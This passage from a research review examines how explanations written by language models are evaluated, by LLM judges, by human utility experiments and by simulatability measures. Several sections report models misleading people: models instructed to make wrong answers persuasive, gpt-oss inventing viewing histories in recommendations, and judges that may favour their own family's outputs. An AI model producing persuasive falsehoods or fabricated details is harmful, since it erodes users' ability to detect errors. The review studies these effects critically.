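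Brassard and colleagues tested 700 crowd workers and chose 28. Five of the 28 rated each explanation on eight criteria, which produced 140,000 ratings. The table shows the alpha for five people, the alpha when GPT-4o replaces one of them at random, and the rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and their majority vote.

| Criterion | What the rater decides | Five people | GPT-4o replaces one | GPT-4o and majority |
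| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supports | Which answer the explanation justifies | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Overall | How good it is, from one to five stars | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Well-written | Whether it is fluent and grammatical | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Related | Whether it is relevant to the question and answers | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Factual | Whether its statements are generally true | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
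| New information | How much it adds, from none to ample | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Unnecessary information | Whether it contains needless statements | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Contrastive | Whether it shows the difference between the answers | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

One explanation shows why separate criteria are useful. When asked why a woman woke up, GPT-3.5 chose "she took sleeping pills" over "her husband was snoring", giving the explanation that sleeping pills directly cause waking. Raters marked the explanation as well-written, related and contrastive, but not factual, and gave it one star.

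Replacing one person with GPT-4o slightly raised the average alpha, from 0.570 to 0.587. Brassard and colleagues take this to mean that the model's ratings fall within the normal range of human opinion. But the test is lenient, because only four of the ten pairs of raters in a panel of five include the model. Gemma 2, a smaller model, correlated at only 0.19 with the majority on unnecessary information, yet putting it on the panel lowered alpha only from 0.43 to 0.34.

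Replacing the whole panel is a stricter test. GPT-4o's correlation with the human majority averaged 0.72 but varied widely between criteria. It was high for whether an explanation contrasts the answers, which is fairly clear from the text, and low for whether a statement is needless. The open model Mixtral had higher correlations on both criteria, 0.93 and 0.54 respectively.

Brassard and colleagues also tried adding a model's vote to a smaller panel. They compared each panel's majority vote with that of all five people:

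- With four people, the correlation was 0.91, and a model's vote raised it by only 0.004.
- With three people, a model's vote lowered the correlation slightly.
- With two people, a model's vote raised the correlation by 0.019, to 0.83. Adding a third person instead raised it to 0.89.
- With one person, a model's vote raised the correlation by 0.016.

The comparison with a third person is somewhat unfair to the model, because that person's vote is one of the five votes that make up the standard. Even so, the gains from adding a model are tiny.

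Brassard and colleagues advise against replacing human raters completely. They suggest relying heavily on models while developing a system or filtering its explanations, and using people, preferably experts, for the final evaluation. They also note that the majority of raters is not always right, so a model's rating may sometimes be right when it differs from theirs.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found almost no link between the overall verdict on GPT-3's explanations and whether they offered new information. But in ACORN, new information was the best predictor of the star rating, with 58% of the total importance in a statistical model, followed by factual accuracy with 20%. New information may have mattered more there because ACORN includes many explanations from CoS-E that add nothing.

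### How fine a scale a judge can use

Huang and colleagues took 300 explanations from a set of fact-checks of political claims, a set of explanations of why a post is hateful, and e-SNLI. People and ChatGPT rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. Huang and colleagues then grouped the ratings into two levels (low and high) or three levels, or kept all seven, and calculated how often ChatGPT chose the same level as people. Each cell shows ChatGPT's F1 score, followed by the score for always choosing the most common level.

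| Explanations | Quality | Two levels | Three levels | Seven levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI | Informativeness | 0.88 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.30 | 0.36 / 0.10 |
| e-SNLI | Clarity | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.43 | 0.51 / 0.16 |
| Fact-checks | Informativeness | 0.97 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.53 / 0.32 |
| Fact-checks | Clarity | 1.00 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.58 / 0.50 |
| Hateful posts | Informativeness | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.28 |
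| Hateful posts | Clarity | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.23 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT matches people on coarse scales but struggles with fine ones. The first half of that conclusion is too generous, because people rated nearly all the explanations of hateful posts as high. A rule that ignores the text therefore scores 0.96 on a two-level scale, and ChatGPT did no better. The strongest evidence that ChatGPT can judge explanations comes from e-SNLI, where its scores were often its lowest but beat the rule by the widest margin on two- and three-level scales.

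The second half is a little harsh, because F1 counts a rating that is one point off on the 7-point scale as completely wrong. ChatGPT's typical error (root mean square) was 0.66 to 0.99 points. That is accurate enough to tell a very poor explanation from a very good one, but not a 5 from a 6.

Comparing two explanations is often easier than scoring one. Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and people which of two explanations was better, and took the correct answers from the earlier 7-point ratings. ChatGPT's average F1 was 4.6 points below people's for informativeness and 3.1 points above it for clarity. Even when the two ratings differed by three points, ChatGPT scored below 0.40 on the informativeness of e-SNLI explanations and explanations of hateful posts. This is a serious weakness, since informativeness is close to meaningfulness.

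### Smaller questions instead of one score

Another approach is to replace the scale with a series of yes-or-no questions. The rubric that Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed sorts explanations into three nested types:

1. A commentary states a choice and gives a reason. It is good if it passes six checks: grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence.
2. A justification is a good commentary that also has evidence. It is good if the evidence is plausible.
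3. An argument is a good justification that also appeals to feelings or qualifies its claims. It is good if its stance is clear.

The evaluator works through the types in order and stops at the first failure.

The accompanying dataset, CUBE, contains about 26,000 explanations by seven people and six language models. The explanations are for answers to four tasks: choosing how a text continues, spotting logical fallacies, reading comprehension, and grading essays by learners of English. Two experts and GPT-4o evaluated 920 of the explanations, and GPT-4o alone evaluated another 4,140.

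Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed a measure of agreement for nested categories. On this measure, the two experts' agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.88 on the individual checks, and GPT-4o scored 0.84 and 0.86 as a third evaluator. But the candidate judges tended to label explanations as justifications, which was also the most common type, so they could agree with people without distinguishing well between types. On a second measure designed to deal with that problem, GPT-4o scored 0.476. This was the best score of the six models, but it gives much less reason than the first scores to trust the 4,140 evaluations that no person made.

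### What the newest judges agree with people about

XAI-Arena is a framework for having an LLM judge rate explanations of models that make predictions from tables, such as whether a customer will leave a telephone company. These are not self-explanations. They come from separate methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input value contributed to a prediction. GPT-5.4 rated them on eight dimensions from 1 to 7, with these average results for explanations in text form:

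| Dimension | What the judge rates | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | How clear the presentation is | 5.70 |
| Perceived simplicity | How intuitive the explanation is | 5.03 |
| Interpretability | How understandable it is overall | 4.82 |
| Faithfulness | How closely it reflects the model's real reasoning | 4.23 |
| Task adequacy | Whether it gives enough information to judge the prediction | 4.09 |
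| Trust calibration | How well it helps the user trust the model the right amount | 3.77 |
| Transparency | How clearly it reveals the model's inner workings | 3.03 |
| Actionability | How much it helps the user take the right next step | 2.89 |

The correlation of 0.693 with people is weaker evidence than it looks. The 48 raters all judged explanations of a single customer's case. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues averaged the ratings for each of four explanations on each of eight dimensions, then calculated the correlation across the resulting 32 pairs. A judge could do well on this test by rating clarity higher than actionability, as people might, without being able to tell a clear explanation from an unclear one. Within single dimensions, the correlation ranged from 1 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability, where the judge nearly reversed people's order. Each of these correlations is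 based on only four explanations, so none is reliable.

The judge's faithfulness ratings are the most doubtful. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared them with an erasure test much like comprehensiveness in ERASER and found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.127). The ratings correlated much more strongly, at up to 0.749, with how stable an explanation is when the input changes slightly. Part of that correlation may arise because SHAP tends to score higher than LIME on both stability and the judge's ratings. The prompt also names the method, so GPT-5.4's ratings may reflect descriptions of SHAP in its training data. Like a human rater, an LLM judge that sees only an explanation and its context can assess plausibility but not faithfulness.

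Wardatzky and colleagues found a case in which people and judges agreed on the wrong explanations. Their film recommender finds a path through a database, for example from a film the user has watched, through its genre, to another film in that genre. The language model gpt-oss then wrote explanations from 18 prompts. The 14 judges rated all of them, and 216 people rated 100 explanations from five of the prompts. Both groups used a 5-point scale to rate six statements, such as whether the explanation helped them understand why they saw the recommendation.

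| What the prompt contained besides the film | People | Judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader is a layperson, aim is transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Reader is a layperson, aim is transparency, viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Reader is a layperson, viewing history | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The path that the recommender followed | 3.12 | 2.61 |

Both groups gave their lowest ratings to explanations based on the path, which is the real reason for the recommendation. People gave their highest ratings to the explanations in the first row, for which gpt-oss was given no information about the user and made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. A real user might have noticed that these details were made up, but the participants were judging recommendations for someone else. A judge that predicts people's ratings perfectly would also rate these explanations highest,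 so Wardatzky and colleagues recommend checking the facts separately.

People disagreed with each other more than the judges did. For the path explanations that the judges rated most consistently, the standard deviation was 1.26 points among people and 0.55 among judges. A panel of judges would therefore underestimate how much people's opinions differ. The judges did not agree closely on exact scores, and their alpha never exceeded 0.30, but they tended to rank explanations similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.66 between pairs of judges. Some judges gave higher scores than others, as in the race-dog example.

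### Longer explanations get higher ratings

In the recommender study, the number of words in an explanation had a rank correlation of 0.458 with people's ratings and 0.506 with the judges'. Both groups also gave higher ratings to text that was harder to read, and this tendency was stronger among the judges.

Longer explanations may get higher ratings because they contain more useful detail, so this result does not prove that length itself raises a rating. The explanations based on the path, which had the lowest ratings, were also the shortest, at about 28 words on average. To separate the effect of length from that of detail, researchers would have to lengthen explanations without adding anything useful, which Wardatzky and colleagues did not do. But the result does suggest that replacing human raters with a language model would not remove a bias towards length.

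One possible remedy is to ask about wordiness directly. When Galvan-Sosa and colleagues made conciseness a separate check, it was the main fault in the models' bad commentaries, at 97% for open models and 99% for closed ones. One of these commentaries, about a fallacy, failed because it repeated details already in the question. Human commentaries more often failed on coherence. But the remedy only works if the judge can recognise padding, and of all the criteria in ACORN, GPT-4o agreed with people least on unnecessary information.

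### Small changes to the prompt

*Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs' Commonsense Reasoning Abilities* (Brassard, 2025) found that language models used as judges are too sensitive to variations in the prompt. They also overreact or underreact to differences between explanations, compared with people.

XAI-Arena deliberately varies the judge's prompt, telling it to act as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user with no technical background. The role accounted for about 71% of the variation in simplicity ratings, which were lowest when the judge acted as an end user. It makes sense that this role would produce the lowest ratings, but XAI-Arena averaged over all four roles when comparing the judge with people, so the comparison does not show whether real managers or end users would give those ratings.

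For the ACORN prompts, Brassard and colleagues tried a short prompt, a vote over several rewordings, and an exact copy of the guidelines for human raters. They also compared asking about one criterion at a time with asking about all eight together. Most models did best with the exact copy and all eight criteria. Because they chose the prompt whose results agreed best with human ratings, the correlations they report may be slightly too high.

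Huang and colleagues found that adding a similar, already rated explanation to the prompt helped ChatGPT compare two fact-checks, but made its comparisons of informativeness worse for e-SNLI and hateful posts. On the 7-point scale, the added example increased the typical error for all three kinds of explanation.

### A judge's preference for its own writing

Model judges may also favour explanations that resemble what they would write themselves. Wardatzky and colleagues cite Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) as evidence that judges tend to prefer answers from their own family of models. They could not test this for explanations, because gpt-oss wrote everything their judges rated.

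Galvan-Sosa and colleagues used GPT-4o to evaluate explanations, including some it had written, so it could have favored its own. They had it answer only the individual checks and did not let it decide whether an explanation was good or bad. This limits the effect of a general preference, but GPT-4o could still be lenient on each check.

A direct test needs explanations from two models, A and B, and ratings from both people and judge A. Let J be the judge's average rating and H the people's. The preference for its own writing is then

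(J(A) − H(A)) − (J(B) − H(B)).

If people rate A's explanations 3.5 and B's 4.0, while the judge rates them 4.5 and 4.0, the judge overrates A by 1.0 and B by 0. The result is 1.0 − 0 = 1.0, and the judge ranks A above B when people ranked B higher. A judge that overrates both models equally scores 0 on this formula. Testing the judge for fairness this way still requires people to rate both models' explanations.

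## Whether explanations help people judge answers

People can rate an explanation highly and still make worse decisions after reading it. Researchers test whether an explanation helps by giving people a task, such as deciding whether a claim is true, and measuring how well they do with and without the explanation. Sun calls an explanation's helpfulness its utility and treats it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

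### Three conditions

The standard design has three groups:

1. People do the task alone.
2. People see the model's answer.
3. People see the model's answer and its explanation.

The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the answer, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the explanation. Suppose people score 60% alone, 75% with the answer, and 74% with the answer and explanation. Without the middle group, researchers would attribute the 14-point gain to the explanation, even though it comes entirely from the answer.

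Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, add that the middle group should also see the model's confidence, a simple aid that an explanation ought to beat. They also compare people's scores with the model's own score. Someone who scores 75% with help from a model that scores 85% would score higher by accepting all of the model's answers.

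The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones:

| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model is right | Appropriate | Underreliance |
| Model is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate |

Let a be the model's accuracy, R the share of its right answers that people accept, and W the share of its wrong answers that they accept. The share of appropriate decisions is then

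aR + (1 − a)(1 − W).

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and people accept 70% of its right answers (R) and 40% of its wrong ones (W). They decide appropriately in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 68% of cases. If explanations raise R to 90% and W to 80%, that share rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. But people are now worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the gap between R and W has shrunk from 30 points to 10. When a model is usually right, an explanation can look useful just by making people more willing to agree, so researchers need to report R and W separately.

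Agreeing with a model's wrong answer is not always overreliance, since the person might have made the same mistake alone. One way to account for this is to have people answer before they see the model's answer, a method Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues credit to Schemmer and others. Researchers can then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to the model's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the model's is wrong.

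### Explanations that raters prefer and explanations that help

In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) tested whether ratings of explanations predict how useful they are to BERT, rather than to a person, in doing the task. They compared the human-written explanations in ECQA and e-SNLI with explanations from two versions of GPT-2, one trained only to write explanations and the other trained both to write explanations and to choose labels.

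Three of the researchers answered five yes-or-no questions about each kind of explanation for 200 items per dataset. To measure usefulness, they gave BERT the explanations as extra input. On ECQA, BERT processed one answer option at a time with its explanation, and the option it scored highest counted as its answer. The table shows the share of "yes" ratings on four of the questions, followed by BERT's accuracy after training on the same kind of explanation.

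| ECQA | Human-written | GPT-2, explanations only | GPT-2, explanations and labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supports the label | 68.2% | 51.3% | 32.0% |
| Factually correct | 59.3% | 44.3% | 33.3% |
| Gives a valid line of reasoning | 49.0% | 28.5% | 10.7% |
| Adds new information | 17.3% | 12.6% | 21.1% |
| BERT's accuracy | 94.5% | 46.0% | 46.8% |

Raters clearly preferred the version of GPT-2 that only wrote explanations, but both versions' explanations were about equally useful to BERT, which scored 33.8% without any explanation. The benefit also depended on how BERT was trained. When it was trained on human-written explanations but tested on GPT-2's, its accuracy fell to 25.3% and 23.1%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. On e-SNLI, raters said that about 81% of each version's explanations supported the label, yet these explanations lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.8% to about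 86.5%.

Kunz and colleagues suspect that raters and BERT disagreed because false statements can contain useful hints. One question is about how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake, and the option to reject is "painful memories". The version that only wrote explanations produced "Painful memories is not a feeling", which is sensible but adds almost nothing. The other version produced the nonsensical claim that a person in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person, but the words "fear" and "embarrassed" might point BERT towards a better option. Of the second version's explanations that added something new, 64% were false.

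Kunz and colleagues did not test this idea. Alternatively, the wording may have revealed whether the explanation was defending or rejecting an option, which BERT could learn and raters would not reward. In either case, a person would get little help from the sentence about bad people. The study shows that ratings can fail to predict what helps a classifier. Only experiments with people can show whether ratings also fail to predict what helps people.

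### Checking a claim against a contract

Most datasets of explanations are unsuitable for testing whether explanations help people judge answers. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues examined 53 of them and asked whether anyone would use a model for the task, whether the inputs were realistic, and whether the task was hard or slow enough for people to want help. CommonsenseQA fails because people don't need a model's help to answer questions such as what a waiter does at the end of a meal. PubHealth, a set of health claims, fails because the model's input includes a professional fact-check of the claim, and a new claim would not have one.

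Only 17 datasets passed. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues kept the six with tasks where mistakes could do more than minor harm, then dropped two because of problems with the data. The remaining four cover clinical trials, scientific claims, Indian court cases and contracts. Some of these judgements, such as how harmful a mistake would be, are subjective.

The researchers chose the contracts for their experiment. Participants with legal or administrative training read a non-disclosure agreement and decided whether a statement agreed with it, contradicted it or concerned something it did not cover. They had to spend between 90 seconds and seven minutes on each statement. After a delay, they could choose to see the answer and confidence of Flan-T5, a language model the researchers had trained for the task.

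The experiment had five versions, with 35 to 40 participants in each. In the table, the version with highlights marked the words that most influenced the model, and the version with training examples showed the three that most influenced its answer. Both also include the feedback from the version with feedback alone. Participants made a first decision, saw the explanation and then decided again.

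| What participants had | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong | F1 points behind the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer and confidence | 76.0% | 28.1% | 17.0 |
| The same, plus an assigned role, a work record and an "I don't know" option | 77.3% | 14.3% | 18.5 |
| The same, plus feedback after each decision | 84.2% | 26.9% | 10.7 |
| Feedback and highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% | 9.6 |
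| Feedback and training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% | 10.0 |

Only feedback clearly improved people's performance. With either kind of explanation, people did slightly better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, as they would if explanations made them more willing to agree. This evidence is weak, because each version had about 220 judgements and the model was right roughly nine times in ten, so the percentages for wrong answers are probably based on about 30 judgements or fewer.

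In every version, people did worse than the model would have done alone. When a person and the model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer at least 80% of the time. People may have relied too much on the model, or the contract may have misled both. The main experiment had no group working without the model, so it cannot separate these possibilities or show whether seeing the answer helped. It also did not test free-text explanations, because there were no human-written ones for training the model.

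### Making wrong answers convincing

Free text could be more persuasive than highlights, since it can argue for an answer. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, use the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. For each of 500 ECQA questions, they picked a wrong option that was only slightly worse than the correct one and told language models to convince an audience that it was definitely correct. Three crowd workers per explanation rated how convincing the wrong option was before and after reading the explanation, choosing 1, 3 or 5.

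| Model that wrote the explanations | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | +0.57 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | +0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 | +0.10 |

All three changes are statistically significant, but only GPT-4's is large, and even that one is hard to interpret. The questions and wrong options were the same for all three models, so the ratings before the explanations should have been similar, yet they differ by up to 0.78. After reading the explanations, people found the options least convincing when GPT-4 had defended them. Ajwani and colleagues did not collect ratings for correct options, so the study does not show whether explanations made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones.

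*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) did include correct answers. It used 100 questions, half about social situations and half about general everyday knowledge, each with the correct answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. People then rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one or both arguments. Palta and colleagues compared these 3,000 ratings with 1,000 earlier ratings of the same answers without any argument.

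| Argument shown | Social questions, right / wrong answer | Gap | General questions, right / wrong answer | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.11 / 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 / 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 / 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 / 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 / 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 / 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 / 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 / 2.24 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap in plausibility between right and wrong answers. Arguments in favour of an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible and right answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for an obvious answer makes people wonder whether it is obvious. With the language models they tested as raters, arguments in favour raised the ratings of right answers too.

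These results are stronger evidence than Ajwani and colleagues' because they cover both right and wrong answers. However, the ratings without an argument come from an earlier study, so different raters could account for some of the difference. For social questions, the overall shift in ratings with supporting arguments was not quite significant (p = 0.069). A lower rating can also be reasonable. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is a bedroom. GPT-4o argued against it by pointing out that many people share a bedroom, which is a fair reason to be less sure.

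The largest of these studies, *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), used harder questions. Its 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI answer and an explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong, and Llama 3.3 wrote an explanation supporting each one. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based their rating on.

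| Basis for the rating | Share of ratings, wrong / right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The explanation | 65.0% / 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 19.9% / 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |

When people relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (the difference of 0.06 points was not significant). Fan and colleagues conclude that persuasive explanations leave people unable to detect errors. But people who know an answer will tend to say they relied on their own knowledge, so those who relied on the explanation may be mostly people who could not have spotted the error anyway. Every question came with an explanation, so the study cannot show how much people would have trusted the answer alone. The researchers also removed the explanations that a language model had rated least trustworthy, which made the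 rest more persuasive than a typical set.

The style of an explanation seemed to matter. Of the 126 combinations of style and content, the two that most increased trust in wrong answers relative to right ones both cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone. Each combination had about 65 ratings, so some of the ranking is due to chance.

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite all three studies as evidence about self-explanations, but in each, the researchers told the model which answer to defend. The explanations therefore resemble those of the fluent writer attached to the "yard" classifier. The studies show how persuasive a model can be when it argues for a wrong answer. They don't test how persuasive it is when it explains its own mistake, since it might then express doubt or reveal the faulty step.

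### When the reader can check

An explanation may still help if the reader can check it. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. In medicine, for example, a model could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

A fact-checking experiment in Sun's thesis comes closest to testing this. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with a language model's verdict and its certainty. The model was wrong about half of the claims. All participants could open the two documents each verdict was based on. They had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

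Participants saw one of three texts. A verdict explanation gave reasons for the verdict, and an uncertainty explanation described which parts of the evidence made the model more or less certain. The third text only restated the verdict and the certainty. For the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, the verdict explanation quoted a document saying that a well-placed windmill could do so within three years. Readers could open the document to confirm the quote.

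In the table, an appropriate choice means using a right verdict or doing more research on a wrong one.

| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | Restatement only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Appropriate choices | 68.3% | 69.6% | 68.7% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |
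| Helpfulness rating (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |

People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the restatement, but did not make significantly better choices with them. Kunz and colleagues found the same mismatch between ratings and usefulness, but in this study people did the task. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. Because it used only eight claims, the results may also depend on which claims the researchers picked.

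The explanations may have saved effort, since people opened fewer documents and chose about as well. This is the best support for the reply, although the study does not show that people finished faster. Reading less is also risky if the explanation is wrong. People who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more and the documents less, so the people who most needed to check the answers may have checked them least.

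Warren and colleagues conclude that people can judge a model's output successfully when they have access to the evidence. That conclusion is generous, because participants still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. The study also doesn't show that having the documents prevented overreliance, because every participant had them.

The other experiments only partly support the reply. In Fan and colleagues' study, people who relied on their own knowledge trusted right answers 1.29 points more than wrong ones. Being able to check an answer seems to protect people, but here the protection came from their own knowledge rather than the explanation. In Palta and colleagues' study, nearly everyone knew enough to judge the answers, yet the arguments still narrowed the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers. Even seeing arguments for both sides narrowed it, which is a reason for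 caution about the proposal for diagnoses. But a doctor could compare the arguments with test results, while Palta and colleagues' raters had no way to look up whether the person in the question shares a bedroom.

Participants in the contract experiment could check everything against the contract, yet neither kind of explanation clearly improved their decisions. In a small follow-up, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues gave people only statements that the model had probably got wrong and warned them about this. Participants most often found the highlights useful for locating the relevant passage, even though the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. An explanation can therefore help a reader find evidence even if it is a poor guide to the answer. It is less clear that this saves work, since the researchers point out that judging an answer well takes some effort, and that with enough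 effort people no longer need the model.

To test directly whether explanations are useful because they help people check answers, an experiment could vary both whether people see an explanation and whether they can open the source documents. If checking is the reason, explanations should improve decisions more for people who have the documents than for people who do not. The researchers would also need to record how long each decision took, since an explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged could still be useful if it halves the reading time.

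## Whether explanations let an observer predict the model

The experiments on contracts and fact-checking measured whether people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. An explanation can also help someone anticipate how the model will answer a new question, including one it will get wrong. This is simulatability. To measure it, researchers have an observer predict the model's answers without explanations and then with them:

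simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations.

A prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

Suppose we change the example so that the race dog is in his yard instead of on the track, and ask the "yard" model again. An observer who has read the explanation that a dog in the middle of a race cannot also be at home will expect "entailment", but the model will answer "contradiction". An observer who has read "I look for the word 'yard'" will correctly predict "contradiction". Only the second explanation helps an observer predict the model, though raters would reject it because it gives a terrible reason for the answer.

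### Tests with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran what they describe as the first experiment to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions. Their 32 participants were undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. They predicted the answers of neural networks that labelled film-review excerpts as positive or negative, or used census records to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations were not self-explanations but came from five methods:

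- LIME lists the most influential words or facts, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the answer almost always stays the same.
- The prototype method shows the known example that the model treats as most similar to the input.
- The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that would change the answer.
- The composite method combines the other four.

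In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's answer and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's answer to the edited version before and after reading an explanation of the original answer. The model was wrong on half of the original inputs, so participants could not succeed just by working out the right answer.

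The table groups the same responses first by kind of data and then by kind of test. The top row shows accuracy without explanations, and the other rows show the change from that accuracy in percentage points.

| | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
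| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME on census records and prototypes on the counterfactual test. About one in 20 would be significant by chance, so even these results need confirmation. The margins of error are 8 to 13 points, so the other methods may also help, even though the study did not detect it. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants also saw the same examples a second time, and practice could account for some of it.

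In one example, the model rated the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative after an edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes. Anchor's explanation was that the answer stays positive as long as "bittersweet" is present, which gave participants no basis for predicting the answer once the word was gone. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after participants had seen explanations from the various methods.

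Participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". They gave LIME and the composite method the highest ratings, although the composite method did not clearly improve their predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted how helpful an explanation was. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. That range does not rule out a modest relationship between ratings and accuracy.

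### When the explanation gives away the answer

In the forward test, participants never saw an explanation of the item they had to predict. This matters because free-text explanations often reveal the model's answer, as the restatement "The dog is not running around his yard" does.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) say an explanation leaks if an observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the input. With T5 as the observer, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E leak, as do about 97% of those in e-SNLI. Leakage is not necessarily a fault, since a good reason usually points to its conclusion. But it makes the observer's raw accuracy a poor measure of how much the reason itself helps.

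The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) therefore treats the two groups of explanations separately. For each item i, let aᵢ be 1 if the observer predicts the answer correctly from the input and the explanation, and 0 if not. Let bᵢ be the same for the input alone. Then

LAS₀ = the average of aᵢ − bᵢ over items whose explanations do not leak

LAS₁ = the average of aᵢ − bᵢ over items whose explanations leak

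LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2.

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak. On those 80 items, explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 75% to 95%, so LAS₁ is 20 points. On the other 20, they lower it from 60% to 50%, so LAS₀ is −10. The average gain over all 100 items is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14 points, but LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so it is only (20 − 10) / 2 = 5. A system therefore cannot do well just by leaking most of its answers.

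The adjustment is imperfect because a leaking explanation of a hard item can earn credit without containing a good reason. When an explanation leaks, the observer can usually get the answer from it, so LAS₁ depends heavily on how often the observer would have failed without the explanation.

Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of four systems built from T5. The systems differed in whether they wrote an explanation before or after choosing an answer, and whether the part that chose the answer received the explanation as input. One system wrote an explanation for each possible answer, then used the explanations as input when choosing between the answers.

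| Source of explanations | CoS-E: accuracy | CoS-E: LAS | e-SNLI: accuracy | e-SNLI: LAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 | 98.4% | 4.3 |
| Explains every option, then answers | 88.5% | 10.3 | 99.8% | 6.7 |
| Explains, then answers from the explanation | 82.2% | 3.8 | 93.9% | 0.6 |
| Answers, then explains | 92.3% | −1.3 | 100.0% | 4.3 |
| Explains without using its answer | 81.1% | −7.1 | 93.7% | −15.8 |

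On CoS-E, the observer predicted answers most accurately for the system that answered first and then explained. But that system's LAS was slightly negative, so the high accuracy is little evidence of the quality of its reasons. Human explanations can also mislead the observer. One CoS-E explanation for the answer "economic boom" is only "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options.

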